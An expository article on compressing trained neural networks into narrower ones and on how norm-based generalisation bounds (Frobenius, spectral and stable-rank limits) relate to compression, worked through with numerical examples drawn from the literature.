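# Compressing a trained neural network into a narrower one, and what this says about generalisation

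## Wide layers, matrix norms and what a generalisation bound says

Compressing a trained neural network means replacing it with a smaller one that computes nearly the same function. Engineers do this to save memory, computing time and energy. Large language models keep most of their abilities when engineers store weights in as few as four bits, remove rows and columns from matrices, or drop whole layers. Wang, Wang and Ziyin (2026), in *Width-Independent Compressibility of Deep Neural Networks*, take the success of such different methods as a sign that they work for the same reason, which may be that a much smaller network can compute the function a wide one has learned.

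Compression also interests theorists because it may help explain why networks do well on new examples. A modern network usually has far more adjustable numbers than it had training examples, so it could in principle memorise those examples and fail on everything else, yet it usually does well on new examples too. Suppose a small stand-in for the trained network does equally well on the training examples. The stand-in has too few adjustable numbers to have memorised much, so its success is evidence that it will also do well on new examples. Arora, Ge and colleagues (2018) turned this idea into a short theorem in *Stronger generalization bounds for deep nets via a compression approach*.

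### Removing a neuron

A feedforward network alternates two operations. A weight matrix multiplies the incoming list of numbers, and an activation function then transforms each entry of the result separately. With three matrices the network computes

f(x) = W₃ φ(W₂ φ(W₁ x)),

where x is the input and φ the activation function. A common choice for φ is the ReLU, which keeps positive numbers and replaces negative ones with zero. Each application of φ produces a hidden layer, each entry of that layer is a neuron, and the number of entries is the layer's width. In a classifier the output is a list of scores, one for each class, and the class with the highest score is the network's answer. Most networks also add a constant, the bias, to each neuron. An extra entry fixed at 1 in every layer absorbs the biases into the matrices, so the formulas can leave them out.

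A neuron in the first hidden layer corresponds to one row w of W₁, which holds its incoming weights, and one column v of W₂, which holds its outgoing weights. The neuron contributes v φ(w·x) to the next layer, which receives the sum of these contributions over all neurons. Removing the neuron deletes the row and the column. In a layer of 1,000 neurons, W₁ goes from 1,000 rows to 999 and W₂ from 1,000 columns to 999, and no other matrix changes shape.

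Deleting a neuron drops a term from the sum, so many methods also adjust the outgoing weights of the neurons that stay. Sometimes this can compensate exactly for the deletion. For example, suppose a network has two inputs, one output and three ReLU neurons, with incoming weights (1, 0), (0, 1) and (2, 0) and outgoing weights 1, 1 and 3. The (2, 0) neuron always outputs twice as much as the (1, 0) neuron, so deleting the (2, 0) neuron and raising the other's outgoing weight from 1 to 7 leaves the function unchanged. Such exact redundancy is a special case. Compression theorems deal with the approximate version, in which a sum of a few terms nearly reproduces a sum of many.

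Setting a neuron's incoming weights to zero doesn't always remove its effect on the next layer. The sigmoid activation, for instance, equals one half at zero, so the neuron still sends a constant. El Cheairi, Gamarnik and Mazumder (2025), in *Theoretical Compression Bounds for Wide Multilayer Perceptrons*, deal with this by replacing the outgoing columns of all such neurons with a single column equal to their sum.

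### Width, rank and sparsity

A network can be smaller without having fewer neurons. A weight matrix can keep its shape but have lower rank, meaning that its rows all lie in a space of fewer dimensions. A 1,000 × 1,000 matrix of rank 50 is the product of a 1,000 × 50 matrix and a 50 × 1,000 matrix, so 100,000 numbers describe it instead of a million. The signal passes through a bottleneck of 50 numbers, but no activation function acts there, and the next layer still has 1,000 neurons. A matrix can also be sparse, with most of its entries zero and the nonzero ones scattered throughout.

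The table shows each kind of compression applied to a hidden layer of 1,000 neurons with a 1,000 × 1,000 matrix on either side. The two matrices hold 2,000,000 weights, and the compression in each row reduces that number to a tenth.

| Compression | What remains | Numbers to store | Width |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep 100 neurons | A 100 × 1,000 and a 1,000 × 100 matrix | 200,000 | 100 |
| Reduce both matrices to rank 50 | Four thin matrices | 200,000 | 1,000 |
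| Keep a tenth of the weights | Two 1,000 × 1,000 matrices, mostly zeros | 200,000, plus their positions | 1,000 |

Structured pruning removes whole neurons, while unstructured pruning removes single weights. *One Shot vs. Iterative* (2025) explains that ordinary hardware handles a smaller dense matrix well, but scattered zeros often need specialised hardware or software before they save any time. However, structured pruning must remove an entire row or column at once, which makes very high compression harder to reach.

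### Frobenius norm, spectral norm and stable rank

Whether a matrix tolerates compression depends on the size of its weights and how that size is spread. The Frobenius norm, the square root of the sum of the squared entries, measures total size. The spectral norm is the largest factor by which the matrix can stretch a vector.

Both norms can be computed from a matrix's singular values. Every matrix has a set of mutually perpendicular input directions that it sends to mutually perpendicular outputs, and its singular values are the stretch factors along those directions. The spectral norm is the largest singular value, and the Frobenius norm is the square root of the sum of the squared singular values.

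The matrix W with rows (2, 2) and (1, −1) has squared entries 4, 4, 1 and 1, which add up to 10, so its Frobenius norm is √10, or about 3.16. W sends the vector (1, 1) to (4, 0), stretching it from length 1.41 to length 4, a factor of 2.83. It sends the perpendicular vector (1, −1) to (0, 2), a factor of 1.41. The outputs are perpendicular too, so these factors are the singular values √8 and √2, and their squares again add up to 10. The spectral norm is the larger singular value, √8, or about 2.83.

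The stable rank is the squared Frobenius norm divided by the squared spectral norm, which for this matrix is 10/8 = 1.25. The ordinary rank is 2, because neither row is a multiple of the other. Ordinary rank counts every direction with a nonzero stretch equally, while stable rank weights each direction by its squared stretch as a fraction of the largest squared stretch. The stable rank therefore lies between 1 and the ordinary rank.

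Ipsen and Saibaba (2024), in *Stable Rank and Intrinsic Dimension of Real and Complex Matrices*, give the example of an n × n matrix whose singular values are 1, 1/2, 1/4 and so on. Its rank is n, but its stable rank never exceeds 4/3, however large n is. Trained networks show a similar but less extreme gap between rank and stable rank. In language models with three billion parameters, the last matrix, which turns internal numbers into scores for possible next words, has a stable rank of about 15 to 20, according to *A Training-Time Diagnostic for Generalization via the Log-Alignment Ratio* (2026).

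It is easy to infer too much from a low stable rank, though. Ipsen and Saibaba prove that deleting a row or column can raise a matrix's stable rank, though it never raises the ordinary rank. For example, a diagonal matrix with entries 1, 1, 1 and 10 has stable rank 103/100 = 1.03. Deleting the column that contains the 10 raises the stable rank to 3. Removing a neuron can therefore leave a matrix that looks more complicated by this measure.

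A stable rank near 1 also does not guarantee that the other directions are dispensable. *Spectral Weight Decay* (2026) objects that one dominant singular value can hold the stable rank near 1 while many other directions remain active. The paper prefers the effective rank, which divides each singular value by their sum and takes the exponential of the entropy of the resulting shares. For the matrix W above, the shares are 2/3 and 1/3 and the effective rank is 1.89, much closer to the ordinary rank of 2 than the stable rank of 1.25 is. Stable rank still appears in the theory because the proofs control errors through the Frobenius and spectral norms.

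### How an error grows on its way to the output

Compressing a layer changes its output, and the change passes through the later layers. Suppose the first-layer outputs of the original and compressed networks differ by a vector u. The next matrix turns this difference into W₂u, whose length is at most the spectral norm of W₂ times the length of u. An activation function with Lipschitz constant at most 1, such as the ReLU, cannot lengthen the difference. The same reasoning applies to each further layer, so the error at the output is at most the initial error times the product of the later spectral norms.

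In a network of ten layers, each with spectral norm 2, an error of length 0.01 after the first layer passes through nine more matrices and can grow to 0.01 × 2⁹ = 5.12. With spectral norms of 1.1, it could grow to at most 0.024. El Cheairi and colleagues measured the largest spectral norm among the fully connected layers of two published networks and found about 3.2 in ResMLP and about 5.5 in TinyBERT, a small language model. Nine layers with norm 3.2 would allow an error to grow about 35,000-fold, although using the largest norm for every layer overstates the growth.

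Compression usually alters every layer and not just one. Neyshabur, Bhojanapalli and Srebro (2017), in *A PAC-Bayesian Approach to Spectrally-Normalized Margin Bounds for Neural Networks*, add up the effects for ReLU networks. Let inputs have length at most B, and let the change to each of the d matrices have a spectral norm no more than 1/d of that matrix's own. Then

change in output ≤ 2.718 × B × (product of the spectral norms) × (sum of the relative changes),

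where the relative change of a layer is the spectral norm of the change divided by that of the original matrix. The constant is the number e. It enters because the altered matrices may themselves be slightly larger than the originals, by a factor of up to 1 + 1/d each, and d such factors multiply to less than e.

B times the product of the spectral norms is also an upper bound on the length of the network's output. If each of ten layers has a relative change of 0.1%, the error is at most 2.7% of that bound. But the actual output may be far shorter than the bound, so an error of that size could be larger than the output itself.

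The product of spectral norms describes the worst case, in which an error lines up with the most-stretched direction of every matrix and loses nothing to the activations. For an error in a random direction, the root-mean-square growth factor at one matrix is the Frobenius norm divided by the square root of the number of inputs. A 1,000 × 1,000 matrix with spectral norm 2 and stable rank 20 has a Frobenius norm of about 8.9, so a random error typically shrinks to about 28% of its length, while the worst possible error doubles. Arora and colleagues base their noise-stability method of compression on this difference.

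### Margins and the generalisation gap

Compression can change a classifier's scores without changing its answer. Suppose a network gives a picture of a cat the scores 4.1 for cat, 3.2 for dog and 0.5 for truck. The margin is the correct class's score minus the highest other score, here 0.9. If compression changes each score by at most 0.4, cat still scores at least 3.7 and dog at most 3.6, so the answer stays the same. If scores can change by 0.5, cat may fall to 3.6 and dog may rise to 3.7, which would change the answer to dog. Compression cannot change a correct answer whose margin is more than twice the largest change in any score.

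The margin error at level γ is the share of examples whose margin is γ or less. At γ = 0 it is the ordinary error rate, with ties counted as mistakes. The margin error never falls as γ rises, because at positive γ it also counts correct answers whose margin is γ or less.

Margins have no natural scale. Multiplying the last weight matrix by ten multiplies every margin by ten without changing the network's answers, but it also multiplies the product of the spectral norms by ten. Norm-based bounds therefore divide the norms by the margin, so a large margin improves the bound only if it doesn't come from large weights.

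The true error of a classifier is the probability that it misclassifies a fresh example from the same source as the training examples. The generalisation gap is the true error minus the training error. *Generalization Error in Deep Learning* (Jakubovitz, Giryes and Rodrigues, 2018), a survey, uses the absolute difference, but bounding the signed difference from above is enough to bound the true error from above. Sample complexity is the number of training examples needed to bring the gap below a chosen level.

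Held-out examples are enough to estimate a particular network's generalisation gap without a theorem. With ten thousand of them, we can be 99% confident that the true error exceeds the measured error by no more than about 1.5 percentage points. Arora and colleagues acknowledge this, but they hope theory will identify simple, measurable properties that well-trained networks share. Those properties might then guide better designs and faster training.

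### From few parameters to a small gap

The counting argument starts with a single classifier g that somebody fixed before seeing the data. On each of the m training examples g is either right or wrong. The examples are independent, so the training error is an average of m independent zeros and ones whose expected value is the true error. Hoeffding's inequality limits how far such an average is likely to stray:

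probability that the gap is t or more ≤ exp(−2mt²).

With m = 50,000, a gap of one percentage point has a probability of at most 0.00005.

This treatment does not apply to a trained network. Wilson (2025) explains in *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different* that training used the same examples to choose the network, so its training error is no longer an average of independent terms. The same problem arises when we pick a winner after the event. If 1,024 people each toss ten fair coins, there is a 63% chance that somebody gets ten heads, but that person's record is no help in predicting the next toss.

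The remedy is to cover every candidate in advance. Suppose the compressed network has q parameters and each can take r values. Then there are r^q possible compressed networks. The union bound limits the probability that at least one of several events happens by the sum of their probabilities. Applied to the event that a candidate has a gap of t or more, it gives a total of at most r^q × exp(−2mt²). Set this total equal to a small failure probability δ and solve for t:

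t = √( (q ln r + ln(1/δ)) / 2m ).

With probability at least 1 − δ, all candidates simultaneously have a gap below t, so the bound holds however training or compression chose among them. For δ = 0.01, ln(1/δ) is about 4.6, while q ln r is in the thousands, so the calculations below omit ln(1/δ).

The original network enters through the margin. Arora and colleagues call it compressible at level γ if some candidate gives every class a score within γ of the original's on every training input. Whenever the original's margin exceeds 2γ, that candidate classifies the training example correctly. Its training error is therefore at most the original's margin error at level 2γ, and the pieces combine into

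true error of the compressed network ≤ training margin error of the original network + √(q ln r / 2m).

Their Theorem 2.1 has this form, with a gap of order √(q log r / m). The published proof treats a margin of γ as sufficient, but two scores can each move towards the other by γ. Halving the permitted score change fixes this step without changing the order of the bound.

The margin thus limits how much the network can be compressed. If the original network classifies most training examples by a wide margin, the compressed network can deviate substantially from it, which permits a smaller q. A larger γ lets q fall further but counts more training examples as errors. A useful bound needs a γ at which both terms are small.

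Suppose r = 256 (eight bits per parameter) and m = 50,000, the size of the training set in CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small labelled pictures. With q = 10,000, the gap is at most 0.74, so a network that made no training errors would be guaranteed an error rate of at most 74%. This guarantee is poor but not quite empty. With q = 1,000, the gap is at most 0.24. Reducing it to 0.1 at the same q would take about 277,000 examples, and each further halving would take four times as many, because the gap is inversely proportional to the square root of m.

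Precision matters less than the number of parameters. Going from eight bits to four lowers the gap at q = 1,000 from 0.24 to 0.17, whereas a tenfold cut in q reduces it by a factor of more than three.

The bound becomes vacuous once q passes about 18,000. One layer of VGG-19, the image classifier that Arora and colleagues studied, has 2,359,296 weights. At eight bits each, that layer alone would make the bound on the gap 11.4, or 1,140%. Counting the original network's weights directly therefore gives no useful bound, which is why the network is compressed first.

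Even a narrow network can exceed the limit of 18,000 weights. A CIFAR-10 picture consists of 3,072 numbers and belongs to one of ten classes, so in a network with a single hidden layer each neuron adds 3,082 weights. At most five neurons fit under the limit.

The q parameters need not be the weights themselves. Arora and colleagues allow the compressed network to use a "helper string", meaning information fixed before the training examples are seen, such as the random numbers from which training started. Only choices made after seeing the data count towards q. A matrix described by its coordinates along a few random directions chosen beforehand therefore adds only one parameter per direction to q.

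By the same rule, if compression uses the data to choose which weights to keep, their positions carry information and must be counted. When a tenth of the weights survive, recording the positions adds about 3.3 per surviving weight to the 5.5 that ln 256 contributes for its value. A narrow network whose shape is fixed in advance doesn't need this extra term. Wilson's version of the theorem handles such cases by giving each candidate h a number P(h), fixed in advance and summing to at most 1 over all candidates. It replaces q ln r with ln(1/P(h)), so that this term is smaller for simple candidates than for complicated ones.

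The theorem applies only to the compressed network, a limitation that Arora and colleagues state in their first remark after it. The original network can agree with the compressed one on the training examples and still differ from it on other inputs, so extending the bound to the original requires a further argument.

### Where the two networks have to agree

The strength of a compression result depends on where it controls the approximation error. Wang and colleagues limit the largest difference between the two networks' outputs over all inputs in a bounded region. Arora and colleagues measure the error on the training inputs, which is all that the counting theorem requires. El Cheairi and colleagues measure the mean squared difference over a distribution of inputs, which may be the training set itself.

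A guarantee on the average error allows large errors on some inputs, but it limits how many. If the mean squared difference is 0.01, at most 4% of inputs can show a difference of 0.5 or more, since otherwise those inputs alone would push the average above 0.01. The counting theorem still applies with such exceptions. Arora and colleagues show that if compression fails on a fraction ζ of the training examples, the bound rises by ζ, which here is at most 0.04.

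El Cheairi and colleagues regard the worst-case measure as too restrictive, because people judge a network by its average loss over data and not by its worst input. That is a fair point if the aim is to predict performance. But if the original and compressed networks agree closely across a region that contains all the data they will be used on, they stay close on new examples as well as old ones. A bound on the compressed network then yields one on the original, which is the exception that Arora and colleagues allow to their own limitation.

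## Which norm limits make a layer's width irrelevant

The counting theorem counts every parameter in a network, whatever its value. A neuron whose weights are all close to zero counts as much as any other, although it hardly affects the output. Peter Bartlett argued in 1996 that the size of the weights matters more for generalisation than the size of the network. Sellke (2023), in *On Size-Independent Sample Complexity of ReLU Networks*, traces today's norm-based bounds to that work. Bartlett cited two common practices that keep weights small: weight decay, which penalises large weights during training, and early stopping, which ends training before the weights grow large.

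These bounds matter for compression because they depend on a layer's norm but not its width, so they are the same for a layer of a million neurons as for a narrow layer with the same norm. Some of the proofs work by compressing the layer.

### One neuron with the whole budget

Most norm-based bounds depend on how well a class of functions can fit random labels. Suppose we replace the label of each of the m training inputs with +1 or −1 by tossing a coin. A function's score is the average, over the inputs, of its output times the random label. The Rademacher complexity is the highest score that any function in the class reaches, averaged over the coin tosses. The generalisation gap of every function in the class is at most a small multiple of this complexity divided by the margin, plus a small term for an unlucky draw of examples.

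For a linear function w·x, let w have length at most M and each of the m inputs have length at most B. The w that best fits the random signs points along the sum of the inputs, each multiplied by its sign. That sum is a random walk of m steps, so its typical length is at most B√m. The complexity is therefore at most M × B√m / m = MB/√m. With M = 10, B = 1 and m = 50,000, this bound is 0.045, regardless of how many coordinates the inputs have.

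*Size-Independent Sample Complexity of Neural Networks* (Golowich, Rakhlin and Shamir, 2017) uses a similar argument for a layer of ReLU neurons. Doubling a ReLU neuron's incoming weights doubles its output, so a neuron whose incoming weights have length ℓ outputs ℓ times what it would if they were rescaled to length 1. The layer's squared score for fitting noise is the sum of ℓ² a² over its neurons, where a is the score of the rescaled neuron. The values of ℓ² add up to the squared Frobenius norm F², so the total is at most F² times the largest a². The total is highest when a single neuron has all of the norm, so adding neurons doesn't raise the maximum.

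A limit on the spectral norm lets the sum of the rows' squared lengths grow with the layer's width. If the limit is S and the width is h, the sum can reach hS². For example, the h × h identity matrix has spectral norm 1, and each of its h rows has length 1, so the sum is h.

### The bounds for deep networks

Let L be the number of weight matrices in a network and h the width of its widest layer. ΠF is the product of the matrices' Frobenius norms, and ΠS is the product of their spectral norms. The bounds below are for a margin of 1. The bound for any other margin is the one given here divided by that margin.

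Neyshabur, Tomioka and Srebro (2015) derived their bound by peeling off one layer at a time. Each layer multiplies the bound by its Frobenius norm and by 2. The 2 is there because the proof must cover noise scores of either sign. The width does not appear in the bound, but ten layers multiply it by 2¹⁰ = 1,024 even if every Frobenius norm is 1.

Golowich and colleagues shrink this factor by peeling inside an exponential. They bound the average of exp(λ × noise score) for a positive number λ and take the logarithm at the end. The factors of 2 now multiply inside the logarithm, where 2^L becomes L ln 2. This gives

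m × complexity ≤ (L ln 2)/λ + λ(B ΠF)² m/2 + B ΠF √m,

and the best choice of λ turns it into

complexity ≤ B ΠF (√(2L ln 2) + 1) / √m.

For ten layers the factor is 4.7 instead of 1,024. The survey *Error Analysis of Deep Learning* (2026) still uses this bound as its norm-based tool.

Bartlett, Foster and Telgarsky (2017) start from the product of spectral norms, which is usually far smaller, and correct it. For each layer, let T be the sum of the lengths of the neurons' incoming weight vectors. Up to logarithms of m and h, their bound is

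B ΠS × (sum over layers of (T/S)^(2/3))^(3/2) / √m.

T lies between F and √h × F, and it reaches the upper end when all neurons have incoming weights of the same length, so the bound can still depend on width through T. It also depends on depth, because T/S is at least 1 and the correction is therefore at least L^(3/2). With 50,000 examples, the bound becomes vacuous at around 37 layers, even if B and ΠS are both 1 and we ignore the hidden constants.

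The PAC-Bayesian bound of Neyshabur, Bhojanapalli and Srebro (2017) is based on how much random noise the weights tolerate. Independent noise of size σ in every weight forms a matrix with a spectral norm of order σ√h, so a wider network tolerates less noise per weight. The bound therefore contains an explicit factor of √h as well as the stable ranks of the layers. Golowich and colleagues report that this bound never improves on that of Bartlett, Foster and Telgarsky. *Towards A Unified PAC-Bayesian Framework for Norm-based Generalization Bounds* (2026) still combines spectral norms with stable ranks, measuring complexity as the squared ΠS times the sum of the stable ranks.

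Sellke refines the bound of Golowich and colleagues by using both the spectral norm S and the Frobenius norm F of each matrix. The ratio S/F is one over the square root of the matrix's stable rank. Let R₀ = 1, and let R_k be the product of S/F over the first k layers. Sellke replaces the factor that grows like √L with 15√(R₀ + R₁ + … + R_(L−1)). If every matrix has stable rank 4, the terms are 1, 1/2, 1/4 and so on, and their sum stays below 2 at any depth. If every matrix has stable rank 1, all the terms are 1 and the factor still grows like √L. The improvement is mostly of theoretical interest, because the constant 15 is large. At stable rank 4, Sellke's factor is about 21, and the older factor exceeds it only beyond about 295 layers.

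| Bound | Size at margin 1, up to constants and logarithms | Depth, apart from the norms | Width, apart from the norms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neyshabur, Tomioka and Srebro | B 2^L ΠF / √m | 2^L | None |
| Bartlett, Foster and Telgarsky | B ΠS (sum of (T/S)^(2/3))^(3/2) / √m | At least L^(3/2) | Logarithmic, but T can add √h |
| Neyshabur, Bhojanapalli and Srebro | B ΠS L √(h × sum of stable ranks) / √m | At least L^(3/2) | √h |
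| Golowich and colleagues | B ΠF √L / √m | √L | None |
| Sellke | B ΠF √(R₀ + … + R_(L−1)) / √m | Between none and √L | None |

### The cost hidden in a product of Frobenius norms

A bound that does not explicitly include width can still be very large. In *Generalization Bounds for Rank-sparse Neural Networks*, Ledent, Alves and Lei (2025) consider matrices with r singular values equal to 1 and all others zero. Every spectral norm is 1, so no layer magnifies its input. But each squared Frobenius norm is r, so the square of ΠF is r^L, and sample complexity grows with that square. With r = 10 and L = 5, r^L is 100,000, and each further layer multiplies it by ten.

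Which bound is smaller depends on the width. Suppose the weights are spread evenly over the neurons, so that T = √h × F. With r = 10 and five layers, the squared bound of Golowich and colleagues contains the factor 5 × 100,000 = 500,000. The squared bound of Bartlett, Foster and Telgarsky contains 5³ × 10h = 1,250h, which is smaller for widths below 400. With ten layers, the second bound is smaller for widths up to ten million. Constants and logarithms would shift these thresholds, but the width-independent bound would still be smaller only for networks that are shallow, extremely wide or close to rank one.

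Golowich and colleagues acknowledge that Frobenius norms of 2 are enough to make their bound grow like 2^L, and they call the assumption that the product of the norms is limited quite restrictive in practice. They also prove that the class of all networks with given Frobenius norms can have a complexity of order B ΠF/√m. A better bound must therefore use some property of the networks besides these norms.

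Golowich and colleagues' depth-free bound is itself a compression argument. Suppose ΠF stays below a fixed value while ΠS does not become tiny. In a very deep network, some matrix must then have nearly equal Frobenius and spectral norms, which means its stable rank is near 1. Such a matrix passes on little more than a single number. They replace it with a rank-one matrix, so the rest of the network becomes a function of one variable. The deep network is therefore close to a shallow one followed by such a function, and the bound no longer depends on depth. However, this bound shrinks only as m^(−1/4), so halving it takes sixteen times as many examples instead of four. At 50,000 examples, it improves on the √L version only for networks of at least a few hundred layers.

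### Why a spectral limit is not enough for ReLU networks

The Frobenius and spectral norms belong to one family, the Schatten norms. To compute one, raise the singular values to the power p, add them up and take the p-th root. The Frobenius norm has p = 2, and the spectral norm is the limit as p grows. Golowich and colleagues show that if p is at least 2, the complexity can reach

B × (product of the norms) × h^(1/2 − 1/p) / √m.

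The exponent of h is zero at p = 2 and positive for every larger p, so the Frobenius norm is the weakest limit in this family that can make the width irrelevant. *Spectrum-Adaptive Generalization Bounds for Trained Deep Transformers* (2026) applies the same family of limits to transformers, the architecture behind language models. Its bound for transformers with limited Frobenius and spectral norms depends less on depth and on the Frobenius norms than earlier bounds do.

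Vardi, Shamir and Srebro (2022), in *The Sample Complexity of One-Hidden-Layer Neural Networks*, see two gaps in the argument against spectral limits. The argument's construction needs a network with several outputs. It also shows only that the Rademacher complexity is large, and large outputs can raise that complexity without affecting the error rate. They therefore count how many inputs the networks within a spectral limit can label in every possible way, with outputs at least ε above or below a threshold. Any method that learns from examples alone needs at least about that many examples.

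Their network has one hidden layer and one output, u·φ(Wx), with outgoing weights u of length at most b. If W has spectral norm at most S, a ReLU network can label a number of inputs proportional to

(bSB)² h / ε²

in every possible way, provided the inputs have enough coordinates. Doubling the width doubles this number. If instead W has Frobenius norm at most F, then about (bFB)²/ε² examples are enough at any width, up to logarithms of m. The two results fit together, since hS² is the largest possible value of F². The Frobenius result holds for any activation function with a limited Lipschitz constant that is zero at zero, while the earlier proofs needed the scaling property of the ReLU.

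The construction starts with m perpendicular inputs of length B, each given an arbitrary label of 0 or 1. W sends nothing to any neuron for an input with label 0. For an input with label 1, it sends +δ to half of the neurons and −δ to the other half, with the signs chosen at random for each input. If all outgoing weights are b/√h, a linear layer would output zero because the positive and negative signals cancel. The ReLU removes the negative signals, so the output is b√h × δ/2.

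Random signs also keep the spectral norm low. An h × m matrix of random signs stretches no vector by more than a constant times √h + √m, although its Frobenius norm is √(hm). When m is at least h, δ can therefore be a constant times SB/√m. The output is then of order bSB√(h/m), which exceeds ε as long as m is below a constant times (bSB)² h/ε². Since W can encode any choice of labels, the network can fit any such choice.

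### How much this rules out for compression

A single ReLU neuron reproduces the outputs of this network on all m inputs, so the theorem does not rule out replacing a wide ReLU layer with one of fixed width. The neuron's incoming weights are the sum of the inputs with label 1, divided by B². Because the inputs are perpendicular, the neuron outputs 1 on each input with label 1 and 0 on the others, and its outgoing weight scales these values to match the network's outputs.

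However, the narrow network has no advantage for generalisation. When half the labels are 1, the length of its incoming weights times the size of its outgoing weight is of order bS√h, so the norm now depends on the original width. Counting parameters does not help either, because m perpendicular inputs need at least m coordinates, which gives the single neuron at least as many weights as there are examples.

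The theorem does exclude a stronger kind of compression, in which every ReLU network with bounded spectral norms has a close approximation whose width and weight norms both stay fixed as h grows, in any input dimension. Such an approximation would have a bounded Frobenius norm, so it could label only a limited number of inputs in every possible way. The original network's outputs would be within a fraction of ε of the approximation's, so the same limit would apply to it, which contradicts the construction.

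A compression theorem can avoid this contradiction by letting the compressed width depend on the Frobenius norm. In the construction, F is of order S√h, so the stable rank grows in proportion to the width. A layer with low stable rank therefore cannot behave this way. The compressed width may also depend on the input dimension. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 coordinates, so at most 3,072 of them can be mutually perpendicular. Beyond some width, further neurons therefore add nothing to the construction.

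The theory is also least complete for a fixed input dimension. For inputs with n coordinates and a Frobenius limit, Vardi and colleagues prove that a sufficiently wide network can label about (bFB/ε) × √n inputs in every possible way. The best upper bound on that number is still (bFB/ε)². If bFB/ε is 1,000 and n is 100, the two bounds are 10,000 and 1,000,000, ignoring logarithmic factors. They leave open which bound is closer to the true maximum.

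### Smooth activations and shared weights

The construction needs the kink of the ReLU at zero. Vardi and colleagues show that for sufficiently smooth activations, a spectral limit is enough to make width irrelevant. If the activation squares its input, a neuron's output (w·x)² is a linear function of the products of pairs of input coordinates. The whole layer is then also a linear function of these products, with a weight vector of length at most bS². The number of neurons therefore drops out of the bound, just as the number of coordinates did for linear functions. Other smooth activations are sums of powers, and the proof adds up each power's contribution to the bound.

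Under this exception, the bound on the number of examples grows rapidly as the activation approaches the ReLU. Vardi and colleagues consider a smoothed ReLU that tends to the true ReLU as its sharpness r grows. With SB = 1, their bound rises about 45-million-fold between r = 1 and r = 3. Smoothness thus makes the width irrelevant in principle, but the bound is not very informative about a network whose activation has a sharp bend.

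Convolutional layers, common in image classifiers, are another exception. They apply one small filter to many patches of the input, so all neurons share the same few weights and cannot produce the independent random signs used in the construction. A spectral limit is therefore enough, though the bound gains a factor equal to the largest number of patches that share a single input coordinate. If the network keeps only the largest response among the patches, the bound has a factor of log h, which Vardi and colleagues prove is unavoidable.

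### Describing a matrix in a few bits

*Generalization Bounds for Neural Networks via Approximate Description Length* (Daniely and Granot, 2019) derives a norm-based bound by explicitly compressing the weights. The paper defines approximate description length as the number of bits needed to describe a random function whose average is the original network and whose variance is at most 1.

The basic tool is a random sketch of a matrix, which keeps one entry and sets every other entry to zero. The entry is picked at random, with a higher chance for entries with larger squares. Its value is divided by the probability of picking it, then rounded randomly up or down to a whole number. A single sketch approximates the matrix poorly, but the average over all possible sketches equals the original matrix. Averaging k independent sketches reduces the variance to at most (2F² + 1/4)/k, for an input of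 length 1 and any one direction of the output.

The number of sketches needed therefore depends on the Frobenius norm, not on the size of the matrix. For a 1,000 × 1,000 matrix with F = 5, 51 sketches bring the variance below 1. Each sketch takes 48 bits to record its position and value, for a total of 2,448 bits. Storing every weight at eight bits would take 8,000,000 bits. The size of the matrix affects the total only through the number of bits needed to record each position, which grows logarithmically with size.

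A short description limits the number of candidates, so the counting argument applies. If n bits give a variance of 1, then n/ε² bits give a variance of ε², so there are at most 2^(n/ε²) candidates at that accuracy. A direct count would give a bound of about n/ε⁴ examples. Daniely and Granot reduce this to about n/ε², up to logarithmic factors, by combining coarse and fine descriptions.

For networks of fixed depth, they assume layers of width h, spectral norms below a constant and input coordinates between −1 and 1. An input can then have length √h, which multiplies the variance of a sketch by h. Each matrix needs about hF² sketched entries to make up for this, and the sample complexity is of order

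hF²/ε² instead of the earlier h²F²/ε².

At a width of 1,000, that is a thousandfold reduction. The bound still depends on the width, and its hidden logarithmic factors are raised to powers that grow with depth.

Activation functions complicate the method because the average of φ(z) is generally not φ of the average of z. If z is +1 or −1 with equal chance, its average is 0 but the average of z² is 1. Multiplying two independent estimates of z solves the problem for squares, since the average of their product is the product of their averages. Higher powers work the same way, which covers the sigmoid and a smoothed ReLU, but not the ReLU itself. The final description explains how to combine many sketches and is not a practical narrower network.

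### Distance from the initial weights

Even the improved bound does no better than counting parameters when the Frobenius norm F is of typical size. Training usually starts from random weights with variance of about 1/h, which gives an h × h matrix a Frobenius norm of about √h. Then hF² is about h², the number of weights in the matrix.

Daniely and Granot therefore describe only the change in the weights since the start of training. The initial weights are fixed before anyone sees the data, so they add nothing to the length of the description, just as the helper string adds nothing in the theorem of Arora and colleagues. The bound is the same, except that F is now the Frobenius norm of the change. They cite measurements in which this norm is often an order of magnitude smaller than the norm of the weights. At a width of 1,000, a change of norm 3 gives hF² = 9,000, compared with 1,000,000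 for the full initial matrix.

Bartlett, Foster and Telgarsky had already measured a weight matrix's distance from a reference matrix, but they used T, the sum of the row lengths of the difference. If training spreads a change of Frobenius norm 1 evenly over h neurons, T is √h, and much of the gain is lost.

For a network with one hidden layer, Daniely and Granot (2022), in *On the Sample Complexity of Two-Layer Networks*, extend the method to the ReLU. They estimate each neuron at a series of accuracies, each finer than the last, and pick one correction at random, so that the expensive fine corrections rarely need describing. The number of examples is about

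b²B² (F² + S₀²) / ε²,

where F is now the Frobenius norm of the change and S₀ the spectral norm of the initial matrix. The width enters only through a logarithm. Magen and Shamir (2023), in *Initialization-Dependent Sample Complexity of Linear Predictors and Neural Networks*, remove even the logarithm for smooth activations, with somewhat worse dependence on the norms. They leave the ReLU case open.

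Lei and Xie (2026), in *Towards Initialization-dependent and Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Overparameterized Shallow Neural Networks*, replace the Frobenius norm of the change with a path norm. For each neuron, they multiply the length of the change in its incoming weights by the absolute size of its outgoing weights, then sum the results. A large change therefore adds little to the path norm if the neuron hardly influences the output. Suppose 1,000 neurons have equal outgoing weights with a combined Frobenius norm of 1, and the change in the incoming weights also has Frobenius norm 1. If all the neurons change equally, the path norm is 1. If only ten change, again equally, it is 0.1. The product of the two Frobenius norms is 1 in both cases.

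Their bound depends on the logarithm of the width and includes a separate term for the size of the hidden layer's outputs at the start of training. That term is independent of width only if the initial weights keep those outputs from growing as the layer widens. They also prove a lower bound on the complexity that matches up to a constant factor. In their experiments, the generalisation bound is below 1 for networks with far more parameters than examples.

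### A Frobenius limit on the first layer alone

The bounds for deep networks so far restrict the Frobenius norm, or something similar, in every layer. Magen and Shamir show that restricting the Frobenius norm of the first layer is enough, if the spectral norms of the other layers are also limited. For inputs of length at most 1, their bound depends on the Frobenius norm of the first matrix and the product of the later spectral norms, but not on width, depth or any other norm.

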